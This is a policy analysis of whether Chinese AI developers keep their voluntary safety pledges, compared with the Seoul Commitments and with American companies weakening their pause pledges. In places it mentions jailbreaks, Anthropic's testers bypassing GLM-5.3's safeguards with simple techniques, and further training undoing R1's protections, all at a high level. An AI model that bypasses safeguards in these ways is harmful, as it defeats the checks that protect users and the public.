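# Verifying whether Chinese AI companies follow their own safety principles

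## The pledges Chinese AI companies have made

Most large Chinese AI companies have signed voluntary safety pledges. The best known dates from December 2024, when 17 companies promised, among other things, to test their models before releasing them. The pledge is public, but it is hard for outsiders to check whether a company keeps it, because the company runs the tests internally, on a model nobody else has yet, and decides what to publish about them.

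Seven developers matter most here. DeepSeek is a start-up that few people had heard of until January 2025, when it released one of the world's best openly available models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, makes the GLM models and raised about HK$31.4 billion from new Hong Kong shares in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Moonshot, a start-up backed by Alibaba, makes the Kimi models. MiniMax, backed by Alibaba and Tencent, makes chatbots that play characters and models that handle several media. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models. ByteDance, which built TikTok, sells its AI to businesses through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine. Many of these companies' models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and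 run them. A company can't recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more.

Pledges like these are a form of self-governance, in which a company voluntarily sets and applies rules for itself beyond what the law requires. The public promise is a stated principle. What the company then does about it is its enacted practice, which includes its staffing, tests, records and decisions to delay or go ahead. A company can be transparent about its practice without anyone having checked what it publishes, for instance in a system card, a document released with a model that reports its tests, results, limits and safeguards. Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the company making it does not control. An unverified claim may still be true, whether the company is Chinese or American.

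### Where the pledges came from

The body behind the December 2024 pledge is China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry association. Its secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One man, Yu Xiaohui, is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, so the line between industry and ministry is thin. CAICT also has a central part in setting national AI standards and in evaluating models, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes, and those roles can pull against each other. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and follows Chinese policy closely.)

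In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made policy recommendations and drew up an earlier pledge, the Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge. Scott Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, traces China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to those recommendations. Singer works on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

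The closer model was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually known as the Seoul Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Zhipu was the only one from China, although the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, according to Singer. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but Zhipu had not published one by then.

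Three days before the Paris summit, the British government added four signatories to the list. Two of them, MiniMax and the investor Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.ai, were Chinese (MLex, 2025). The UK government page had not changed again by June 2026, so the list had three Chinese signatories in total.

By then, most of the Chinese industry had signed a domestic pledge. The China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) launched its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* on 24 December 2024, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called them the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. The English translation that is easiest to find lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", MiniMax under its company name, Shanghai Xiyu, and ByteDance only through Volcano Engine. The list also includes Baidu, Huawei and China Mobile, but not Moonshot.

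| Developer | Seoul Commitments | AI Safety Commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | Yes |
| Zhipu / Z.ai | Yes, May 2024 | Yes |
| Moonshot | No | No |
| MiniMax | Yes, February 2025 | Yes |
| Tencent | No | Yes |
| ByteDance | No | Yes, through Volcano Engine |

A "no" in this table means only that the company made no promise in that place. It is not evidence that Moonshot tests less than its rivals.

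CAICT soon asked the signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. It cited two American companies' safety frameworks as examples of what it wanted, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

### The 2025 update and who stands behind it

The revised text came out under the name of a newer body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Those institutes test models themselves, but *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own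 AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA does not, although some of its members do. Its main job is to represent China in conversations abroad, and in 2026 Zhao, writing for Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, still described it as a platform for dialogue and cooperation.

Its relation to the state was unclear at first. In July 2025, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said publicly that several institutions had set it up with government support. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes this as the first such confirmation from an official.

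He was speaking at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in the 26 July session where Yu Xiaohui and representatives of other institutions released the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework (the Commitments Framework). It has seven commitments, one more than the 2024 text. The first five are unchanged except for small edits to the English. CnAISDA's members rewrote the sixth and added the seventh.

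It is unclear which companies signed this second text. The preamble presents it as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks, and no list of companies comes with it. At about the same time, CAICT and AIIA opened a website that showed five more companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) next to the original 17. Concordia AI treats these five as new signatories of the updated pledge, but the site also briefly summarizes how companies implement "the 6 commitments", which sounds like the older text. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from the second round. That description seems too strong, because DeepSeek signed in 2024, nothing suggests that it withdrew, and there may never have been a separate round of company signatures for the 2025 text.

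### The seven commitments

The wording below follows CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which CAICT released in Chinese and English side by side.

In the first commitment, on organisation, a company promises to put someone in charge of AI safety and security and to have a specialist team that assesses risks. It also promises to set "realistic" risk baselines, take appropriate precautions when it releases a model as open source, and manage risk from development through to deployment. Some of this would be easy to confirm, such as whether the company has a head of safety, but the company has not promised to publish that person's name.

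The second promise is to test models. Before releasing or updating a model, a company will have specialists red-team it, which means deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully. For large models, the company will also examine general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. This list includes fields where a bad answer can hurt a customer, but not weapons or cyberattacks.

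Commitments three and four are closer to ordinary corporate security. The third commits a company to protecting its training data against poisoning (corrupted examples inserted so that the model learns the wrong thing), encrypting business data, and preventing its models from leaking trade secrets, private information or documents that users upload. The fourth commits it to monitoring the hardware and software that its AI runs on, staging attacks on its own systems to find vulnerabilities, and keeping an emergency plan that assigns responsibilities and provides for improvements after an incident. Staff are to "identify and report" weaknesses, though to whom is unspecified.

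The fifth commitment is transparency, which outsiders can test most directly because anyone can notice a missing document. The company will disclose its safety governance measures and describe its models' capabilities, intended uses and limitations. It will also inform the public of possible risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. This last requirement is easy to meet, since a paragraph of warnings in the terms of service would arguably be enough.

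In the 2024 version of the sixth commitment, companies promised research on the risks of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and of embodied AI such as robots, including "uncontrollable elements" in them. The 2025 version replaces this with a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios", but defines neither term. At the same session, Yu Xiaohui warned specifically about misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the people promoting the pledge had particular dangers in mind but left them out of the text. The revision also removed "uncontrollable elements", the only phrase in either version that came close to addressing the risk of humans losing control of an AI system.

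In the seventh commitment, a new one on cooperation, companies pledge to join international discussions on AI safety, share good practice, and support public education and skills training to narrow the gap between people who have AI and those who don't. Sending a speaker to a conference would count towards this commitment.

### What Seoul asks for that the Chinese text does not

The two sets of pledges overlap substantially. Both cover red-teaming, internal responsibility for safety, public information about what models can and can't do, and research. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, since some of the language is identical. The Chinese companies promised more in some areas, with fuller requirements on data and infrastructure and a specific line on open source, where Chinese developers are strongest. The Chinese text also applies to AI models generally, whereas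 the Seoul Commitments cover only frontier systems, those that match or exceed the most advanced existing models.

The big difference is that the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes thresholds. A company has to set out in advance the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose that point, and give examples. It also assesses how close its models are to the threshold and describes what it will do if one reaches it. In the extreme case, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that can walk a novice through making a nerve agent. If a test finds that its model can do this, and the company can't reduce the risk, it must not release the model. An outsider with the company's framework and the test result could tell whether the company kept its word.

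The closest thing to a red line in the Chinese text is the "risk baseline" in the first commitment. Each company sets its own baseline to suit its needs, and has not promised to publish it, justify it or take any particular action when a model falls short. Singer suggests an economic reason for the lack of red lines. They might have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI and people still remembered its recent crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible, but it is a guess about motives.

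The Seoul Commitments are also voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them and no appointed inspector. Companies may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, which gives them a lot of discretion. But the commitments set a deadline for companies to produce a document, so anyone could see which companies had done so.

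### Reading the wording closely

The Framework's preamble calls the Chinese companies' commitments a code of conduct and, in the Chinese text, opens signatories to supervision by all sectors of society. But the Framework contains little that a supervisor could use. Signatories promise to red-team before release, but a company that spends an afternoon on this and one that spends three months could both truthfully claim to have kept the promise. The Framework sets no minimum amount of testing, no deadline and no penalty for skipping it, and it gives nobody the job of checking. The fifth commitment covers governance measures and the limits of models but not test results, so a company could keep its results private and still comply.

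The only firm date so far, 15 March 2025, was in CAICT's request to the companies, not in the pledge. When it announced the Framework, CAICT also said it would work with signatories through disclosure and "testing and verification" (测试验证). That would be a real step, but the announcement had no timetable and no description of who would test what.

The English and Chinese versions of the pledges differ. The English preamble calls self-discipline a foundation for gaining the trust of the international community, while the Chinese calls it the key to society's trust (社会信任), with no mention of the international community. In the second commitment, the English has companies "rigorously" testing their models, a word missing from the Chinese. But the Chinese is more exact about the method. It commits companies to red-team testing (红队测试), while the English refers only to unspecified tests by red-teaming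 experts. CnAISDA's name also puts safety before development in English and the reverse in Chinese.

These differences are small, and a translator writing for two audiences could have introduced them all without intending to mislead. But they matter to anyone judging a company against its promise, because there is no clause on which version prevails. For example, a critic who accused a company of failing to test "rigorously" would be relying on a word that appears only in the English version.

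### Does the ministry's backing give the pledges weight?

Singer argues that signing matters because Chinese companies have more explicit ties to government than Western ones, and industry initiatives in China usually follow official priorities. CAICT sits under the industry ministry, which also guides AIIA, so on this view a company that signs is making a promise in front of a body that can affect its future. He also cites the precedent of 2019 to argue that self-discipline may turn into regulation, which would give companies a reason to get their practices in order early. Concordia AI notes that the 2024 pledge has no binding enforcement, but it took CAICT's request for details as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation.

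China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) replied to Singer's idea of a "surprising consensus" between American and Chinese developers. It argued that the Communist Party's goals for AI as a source of national strength tightly constrain what individual companies and scientists can do, and that parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. If that is right, pressure from the ministry, though real, may push companies towards something other than what a foreign reader understands by "safety".

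Both arguments are about incentives, which fall short of evidence of conduct. The 2019 precedent shows that AIIA's recommendations can become law, but not that anyone checked whether the companies that joined the earlier pledge had kept it. Ministry backing is a reason to expect companies to take the 2024 promises more seriously than a press release, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek or Tencent red-teamed its latest model.

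The texts appear not to have changed since July 2025. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* would probably cover a change, and none of its headlines through 29 October 2026 mentions a revised Framework or new signatories, though a minor update might not make a headline. AIIA has meanwhile led a separate set of safety commitments for AI agents, which 13 Chinese companies signed, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Agents were among the subjects dropped from the sixth commitment.

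## What it means to follow a principle, and how practice departs from it

A company can meet the literal terms of a promise and still do very little. To judge whether Alibaba or Tencent follows its pledge to red-team models before release, an evaluator must first decide what following it would involve. It helps to split this into five questions. Has the company turned the promise into a specific rule? Has it given the rule staff and money? Does it apply the rule to every release? Does the work achieve its purpose? Has a result ever changed or delayed a decision?

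The questions get harder to answer from outside in roughly that order. A rule is a document, and a company can post it online whenever it likes. Whether a bad test result would stop a launch depends on a conversation among a few executives, and outsiders usually hear about it only if the company chooses to tell them. For the promise to red-team before releasing or updating a model, the questions work out like this:

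| Question | Facts that would settle it | Reading that makes the promise almost impossible to break |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A dated document naming the models, the harms to test for and the person who approves the launch | The pledge itself counts as the rule |
| Staff and money | The number of testers, their hours and their computing budget for each model | A few engineers with other jobs count as the specialists |
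| Every release | A full list of releases, with an earlier test record for each | Only a new version number counts as an update |
| Effect | The failures that testers found, the fixes and the results of a retest | Any test will do, because the pledge names no effect |
| Decisions | Planned and actual release dates, reasons for any change, and who can say no | The company promised to test, and may ignore the results |

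None of the readings on the right is absurd. A company that relied on all of them could have two engineers try some well-known jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) on each major version, file the results and launch on schedule, and nobody could show that it had broken its word. The five questions therefore set a higher standard than the wording does, and a company can do badly on some of them without breaking its promise.

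### Working through the red-teaming promise

The rule would take a page or two. The company should write it before the release it covers, because a rule written afterwards could just describe what the company did. An internal rule counts, but an outsider who finds no published rule can't tell whether the company has none or keeps it private, unless the company promised to publish one.

Signatories of the Seoul Commitments promise "sufficient resources" without giving a figure for staff or money. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI and grades companies on safety, asked developers how many technical staff worked in their safety teams. Zhipu replied that this was confidential, but a year later, for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it reported a "Safety Center" with ten or more technical staff, who work on immediate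 product safety such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI described its teams in both years without giving a number. In 2025 xAI reported three people on safety engineering and one on product safety. These are all the companies' own figures, and they mean little without a count of releases, since ten people might be plenty for two launches a year but far too few for twenty.

A promise to test every release is hard to verify, and a single untested release would break it. If a company releases twenty models in a year and publishes system cards for three, a reader of those cards can't tell whether it tested the other seventeen. It can also be unclear whether the tested and released versions count as the same model. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that it had not mentioned them in the summary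 of the model's documentation. Z.ai and Anthropic both answered that they had released the version they tested. Google's disclosure may make it look worse than a company that made similar changes but said it had released the version it tested.

"Release" is ambiguous too. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after the company had deployed the model broadly to its own staff. The tests were on time if release means public launch, but late if it includes thousands of employees using the model for their daily work.

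Companies red-team their models to find harmful behaviour and fix it, but there is little evidence about this step. In its 2025 survey answers, Zhipu said that before releasing its flagship model it had done a demanding kind of test, in which the tester trains a copy of the model to be good at a dangerous task. This shows how much harm someone could do by retraining the model in the same way. The test matters a lot for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it. Zhipu listed biological, chemical, cyber, persuasion and political risks among the areas it had tested. OpenAI and xAI said they had done no such testing. OpenAI explained that it keeps its weights private and tests versions of its models that don't refuse requests, which it considers the right check for its situation.

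Going by its answer, Zhipu did more than OpenAI on this point. But it supplied no results with the answer, and the institute's reviewers in 2026 found little or nothing of substance to assess in Z.ai's risk testing. Z.ai may well have run the tests, but its answer doesn't show what they found or whether the company fixed any problems.

The best public evidence about Z.ai concerns the hardest question, whether safety work ever changes a decision. On 14 August 2026, the company announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only selected security partners would get access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai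 Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights was a real, dated decision. It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Z.ai announced the length of the delay before it had finished the work. The two weeks might have been a deadline that a bad result could extend, or a launch schedule that included some testing. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what result would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private for longer.

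A delay also does not show that the safeguards worked. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's testers could bypass the safeguards with relatively simple techniques and weaken the model's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities. Anthropic sells a competing product and keeps its own weights private, so it has an interest in this finding. Z.ai itself had conceded that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were released.

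It is no easier to tell who can stop a launch at American companies. The institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

### Decoupling

Sociologists call the gap between an organisation's policies and its work "decoupling", an idea John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because the people whose approval they need expect them, whether or not the policies help with the job. A firm without the expected department or procedure looks careless, and may lose customers, funding or official goodwill. But following all these policies strictly would often interfere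 with daily work, so the organisation keeps them to retain approval and lets the work carry on separately.

Meyer and Rowan also described how such a gap lasts. Goals stay vague, inspections are rare or ceremonial, and people assume one another's good faith. In their example, a hospital's goal is to treat patients rather than cure them, so it can report its treatments without reporting how many patients it cured. An AI company could similarly report its red-teaming sessions without reporting whether they made its models safer. The Chinese pledge has vague goals and no inspector, which would make decoupling easy but does not show that it has happened.

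Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a second form, means-ends decoupling, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). Organisations carry out a policy diligently, but it has little connection to its purpose. In the first form, policy-practice decoupling, they adopt a policy and don't carry it out. For example, a company might have thirty testers run 10,000 prompts on every model, nearly all of them checking for offensive language, while criminals use the model to break into computer networks. The company would be following its testing rule in full without having any effect on the danger that people are most worried about.

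Bromley and Powell thought this second form was spreading as outside pressure for audits and reports grew. Checks on AI companies could have the same effect if they count only procedures, because a company could then replace a policy it ignores with one that keeps people busy but achieves nothing.

A company can depart from its own safety principles without anyone lying. Suppose its website states that it red-teams every release, but it releases a model without doing so. If managers knew and left the statement up to reassure customers, they deceived those customers. If the policy team wrote the statement in good faith and the product team, working to a deadline, never looked at it, the company's policy was decoupled from its practice. If the company tried to hire someone who could test for biological weapons risks and failed, it lacked the capacity to follow its policy, although continuing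 to make the claim while knowing it was false would be deception.

To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need to know who knew what and when, and whether the safety team had asked for money and been refused. From outside, they look the same as each other and as a case where the company tested the model but told nobody.

### Zhipu's missing safety framework

Most of these difficulties disappear when a company promises to publish something. Zhipu, for example, signed the Seoul Commitments and so promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and anyone can look for the document.

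Zhipu has given contradictory answers about whether it has published its safety framework. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey, it answered "Published & Implementation in progress", and the institute repeated that status in its grading sheet in late 2025. But METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models and collects companies' safety frameworks, listed Zhipu in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* among the signatories that had not published one. For the institute's July 2026 index, Zhipu answered "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute also recorded none, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

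It is unclear why the answer changed. Whoever filled in the 2025 form may have had another document in mind, such as the AIIA pledge, or may have misread the options. Deliberate deception is also possible, but it would be odd, since anyone could ask for a link. The episode raises doubts about the index as well as Zhipu. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it, but it could have tested this claim by asking for the document before passing it on.

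Zhipu missed its deadline, so it broke its promise rather than merely leaving it unverified. Why it did so is a separate question, but policy-practice decoupling fits the outward pattern well, since the company gained the standing of a signatory in Seoul and then did not do what it had signed up to. A shortage of people or money is a less convincing explanation. Zhipu has a safety team of ten or more and billions of Hong Kong dollars in new capital, and companies much smaller than Google, including Cohere, Naver and the start-up Magic, have all published frameworks.

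Zhipu may have faced obstacles that money doesn't remove. Under the Seoul text, companies should define their risk thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and Zhipu may have been waiting for guidance, though this is speculation. The company also told the institute, in both surveys, that it has a written policy of notifying regulators if a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said it had no such policy. If Zhipu's answer is accurate, it has some kind of internal threshold that outsiders can't see.

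Besides Zhipu, the signatories without a framework in a later copy of METR's list include MiniMax and 01.ai from China, Mistral from France, Inflection AI from the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia was on the earlier list but has since published a framework. AI Frontiers similarly concludes that no Chinese signatory has fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere is patchy. MiniMax and 01.ai joined only three days before the summit, which partly excuses them for missing the original deadline, but the excuse gets weaker each month they go without a framework.

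### Facial recognition and the Uyghur-detection reports

It is harder to judge whether a company has kept its promise when the promise is an ethical value. Megvii, a Beijing facial-recognition company, published guidelines for the use of AI in July 2019, with fairness and diversity among its principles. In December 2020, IPVM, an American publication that covers the surveillance industry, and the *Washington Post* reported on a Huawei document about a test of Megvii's software on Huawei equipment. The functions that passed included a "Uyghur alarm", which could alert the police when a camera identified a member of the mostly Muslim minority that the Chinese state has detained in large numbers in Xinjiang.

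In the newspaper's report, *Huawei tested AI software that could recognize Uighur minorities and alert police, report says* (2020), Drew Harwell and Eva Dou reported that both companies acknowledged the document was real. Huawei said that this was only a test, with no real-world application, and that it does not provide custom algorithms. Megvii said that it does not design its systems to target or label ethnic groups.

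The test took place in 2018, before Megvii published its guidelines in July 2019, so it doesn't by itself show that the company broke them. To establish a breach, an investigator would have to know whether the function stayed in Megvii's products after the guidelines were published, and whether any customer could switch it on. In its reply, Megvii didn't settle either question or explain why software not designed to label ethnic groups passed a test of doing so.

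About a week later, Raymond Zhong reported a similar discovery in the *New York Times* article *As China Tracked Muslims, Alibaba Showed Customers How They Could, Too* (2020). IPVM had found pages on Alibaba's cloud computing website that showed customers how to detect the faces of Uyghurs and other minorities in images and videos. Alibaba said that it was dismayed to learn of the feature, that the feature had existed only in a testing environment, and that no customer had used it. The company also said it had removed ethnic tags from its product and would not allow anyone to use its technology to target or identify particular ethnic groups.

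If Alibaba's account is right, the company had no working rule that stopped one of its teams from building the feature, and senior people learned of it from journalists. That would resemble decoupling, with an engineering team acting separately from head office. The reply is also consistent with Alibaba minding the publicity more than the feature. Outsiders could confirm that the web pages were gone, but not what engineers had removed from the software or whether the claim that no customer had used the feature was true.

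These reports are good evidence that the companies built or tested the capability, but much weaker evidence that Megvii broke its published principles, partly because of the timing and partly because it is unclear which functions "fairness" rules out. If Megvii had promised in July 2019 to ship no product that classifies faces by ethnicity, one later product manual could have settled whether it broke that promise.

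### American pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that four American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or voided much more specific pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy included such a pledge. Under version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic would instead consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors are doing. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework likewise lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

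One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Those views are relevant to how harshly they judge the change, but anyone can see the change itself by comparing the old and new texts.

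The companies defend flexibility by arguing that a developer that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. This is a serious argument, but rivals also existed when Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. If the argument is good now, it was also a reason not to make the unconditional promise then.

Weakening a pledge differs from breaking one, since a company that rewrites its rule before the rule applies never has to violate it. In one sense this is the opposite of decoupling, because the company brings its stated policy closer to what it is willing to do, and gives up some public approval to do so. That may be more honest than leaving in place a pledge it would not honour, but it does not help anyone who relied on the original.

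All four companies had also signed the Seoul Commitments, Google DeepMind through its parent. The commitments allow a company to change its approach, including its framework, as the science evolves, provided that it publicly explains the changes and its reasons. But they also include a promise not to release a model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds, with no exception for competitors' actions. A company that released such a model because of what competitors did would find it hard to claim that it had kept the promise.

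Anyone checking Anthropic also has to know which version of its policy was in force on a given day. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Because the old texts are still available, outsiders could see that Anthropic had weakened its pause commitment. They could not see whether a signatory of the Chinese pledge had quietly lowered an internal "risk baseline", because it never promised to publish one.

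Companies that make precise promises are at a disadvantage, because critics can catch them when they retreat, while a company that promises only to be responsible can change its conduct without anyone noticing. But outsiders can check only the precise promises. Anyone can confirm online that Zhipu had no published framework long after February 2025 and that Anthropic's pause commitment changed in February 2026. Both promises had a date and specific content, and the companies' nationality did not affect how easy they were to check.

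## What the companies have disclosed about their own safety work

Most of what outsiders know about safety work at Chinese AI companies comes from the companies themselves. In July 2025, 18 of them described their practices for a website that CAICT and AIIA run. Some developers have also published test results in technical papers, and Zhipu (Z.ai) has publicly explained why it delayed a release. Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, where a false statement to investors can be a crime.

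How much a reader can learn depends on the type of document:

| Document | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation statement | The company claims to follow a practice | Whether the practice exists, and how often the company follows it |
| Technical report or system card | The company reports certain scores on tests that it chose | Which tests it left out, and whether a bad score would have mattered |
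| Research paper | The company's researchers understand a problem and have a method for it | Whether the product teams use the method |
| Release announcement | The company made a decision and gave a reason | Whether it had other reasons |
| Stock-exchange filing | The company was willing to tell investors this despite the legal risk | Anything too vague to be false |

### The July 2025 statements

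According to CAICT's 2026 research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, 22 companies had signed the AI Safety Commitments and 18 companies had taken part in the disclosure. The website presents 43 "typical practices" under the six commitments of the 2024 text, including practices on safety teams, risk management, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

An outsider would most like to see a company's risk baseline and red-teaming method. But when the website opened, Concordia AI found that its summaries were brief, fairly generic, and gave little insight into any one company. The number of practices listed is also low. There would be 108 if each of the 18 companies had described one for each of the six commitments. CAICT may have merged similar answers or picked the best ones, so the shortfall doesn't mean that the companies had nothing to report.

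CAICT's own report shows how little public detail there can be about a company's safety work. In a passage on how companies organise this work, it names Microsoft's internal bodies and cites the company's public transparency report. It then says in one unsourced sentence that Tencent, Alibaba and others have also set up governance bodies. Elsewhere it says Alibaba manages risk throughout a product's life and sets compliance requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property, but it doesn't list the requirements. Alibaba may have a long and demanding rulebook, but nobody could use this description to check whether the company follows it.

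Other examples in the report are more concrete. Tencent's Zhuque Lab built a scanner, AI Infra Guard, that looks for known vulnerabilities in 30 kinds of AI software component. China Mobile has issued an internal guide to AI security risks. The speech-recognition company iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and tests the platform with simulated attacks. An outsider could ask for specific evidence of this work, such as the guide or the results of an audit. But these are mostly ordinary computer security measures. Tencent's scanner, for example, doesn't test whether the company's Hunyuan model would help someone plan a poisoning.

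CAICT is also close to the companies it describes. It thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile and others for their guidance and support with the report. This is normal for an industry study, and often only the companies know the details, but it makes the report more like a trade association's account of its members than an inspector's findings.

CAICT does not claim to have checked the statements either. Six months after announcing "testing and verification", it still described that step as something for the future. It suggested that industry could use the pledges, controlled trials and three-way cooperation to carry out tests, which would help ensure that what companies disclose is true and works in practice.

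CAICT has since invited companies to register for a 2026 round of safety assessments, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Testing a model is useful, but it won't confirm what a company wrote about its safety team or emergency plan.

### Whether DeepSeek took part

Three analysts wrote in AI Frontiers that DeepSeek was absent from the "second round" of commitments, which a reader called highly misleading. The reader said that the second round was only AIIA's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed, in July 2025, how it was implementing the first round.

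The second round's Framework has no list of company signatures, so DeepSeek can't be missing from one. The Framework is also more than a work plan. The plan is only a short passage in CAICT's announcement about what it will do next.

The claim that DeepSeek filed a disclosure is plausible but unconfirmed. DeepSeek was one of the original signatories, and most signatories seem to have taken part. But if all 18 companies that took part were signatories, four of the 22 signatories did not, and CAICT doesn't name the companies in either group in its report. The reader cited the disclosure website as a whole. A dated copy of DeepSeek's own entry would confirm the claim.

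If the entry exists, the analysts were wrong to present DeepSeek as an exception. The entry would still be DeepSeek's description of itself, and Concordia AI's complaint about generic summaries would presumably apply to it too.

In July 2026, after the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, described measures at several companies, including DeepSeek. According to Merits & Tree's digest, DeepSeek had added anomaly-detection algorithms to its data collection and preparation, which fits the third commitment, on poisoned training data. MiniMax was identifying and blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software, Zhipu had built a model to review content in several media, and Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking and digital fingerprint matching.

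The regulator described each company's measure in about a line and gave no figures for how well it works. It did give figures for its own enforcement, including more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products that it had dealt with. It is unclear whether officials inspected the companies' measures or repeated what the companies had told them. MiniMax's claim is the easiest to test, because anyone with an account could ask its chatbot for a phishing page. Testing DeepSeek's claim would require access to its data pipeline.

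### What DeepSeek has published

When companies give figures, they tend to put them in technical papers. In its 2025 count, Concordia AI found that 3 of 13 frontier developers in China had given details of safety assessments in their research publications. The count covers only what companies published, so the other ten could include developers that tested for months and kept the results private, as well as developers that did no testing. The figure is about a year old, and Concordia AI published a new edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* in July 2026.

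DeepSeek's best-known safety disclosure came with its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The company said that R1 had a moderate level of safety on its own, comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a superior level when combined with a separate risk control system. It supported this with data from public benchmarks and its own test questions, including tests in several languages and with jailbreaks.

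The two ratings apply to different users. The risk control system screens conversations outside the model, so it protects only people who use DeepSeek's own service. People who download R1 get no screening unless they build their own. The lower rating therefore matters more for an open-weight model. Even that rating may not hold, since DeepSeek acknowledged in the paper that further training could undo the model's built-in protections.

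The dates limit what the paper can prove about the pledge. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after signing the pledge to red-team models before release, and the test results appeared eight months after R1 did. DeepSeek may have run some or all of the tests before the release, but a dated test record would be better evidence of that than a journal article. The tests also mostly measure whether R1 gives harmful answers, not how much it would help a trained chemist who already knew most of the steps. Many of the thresholds in American safety frameworks are based on that second, harder question.

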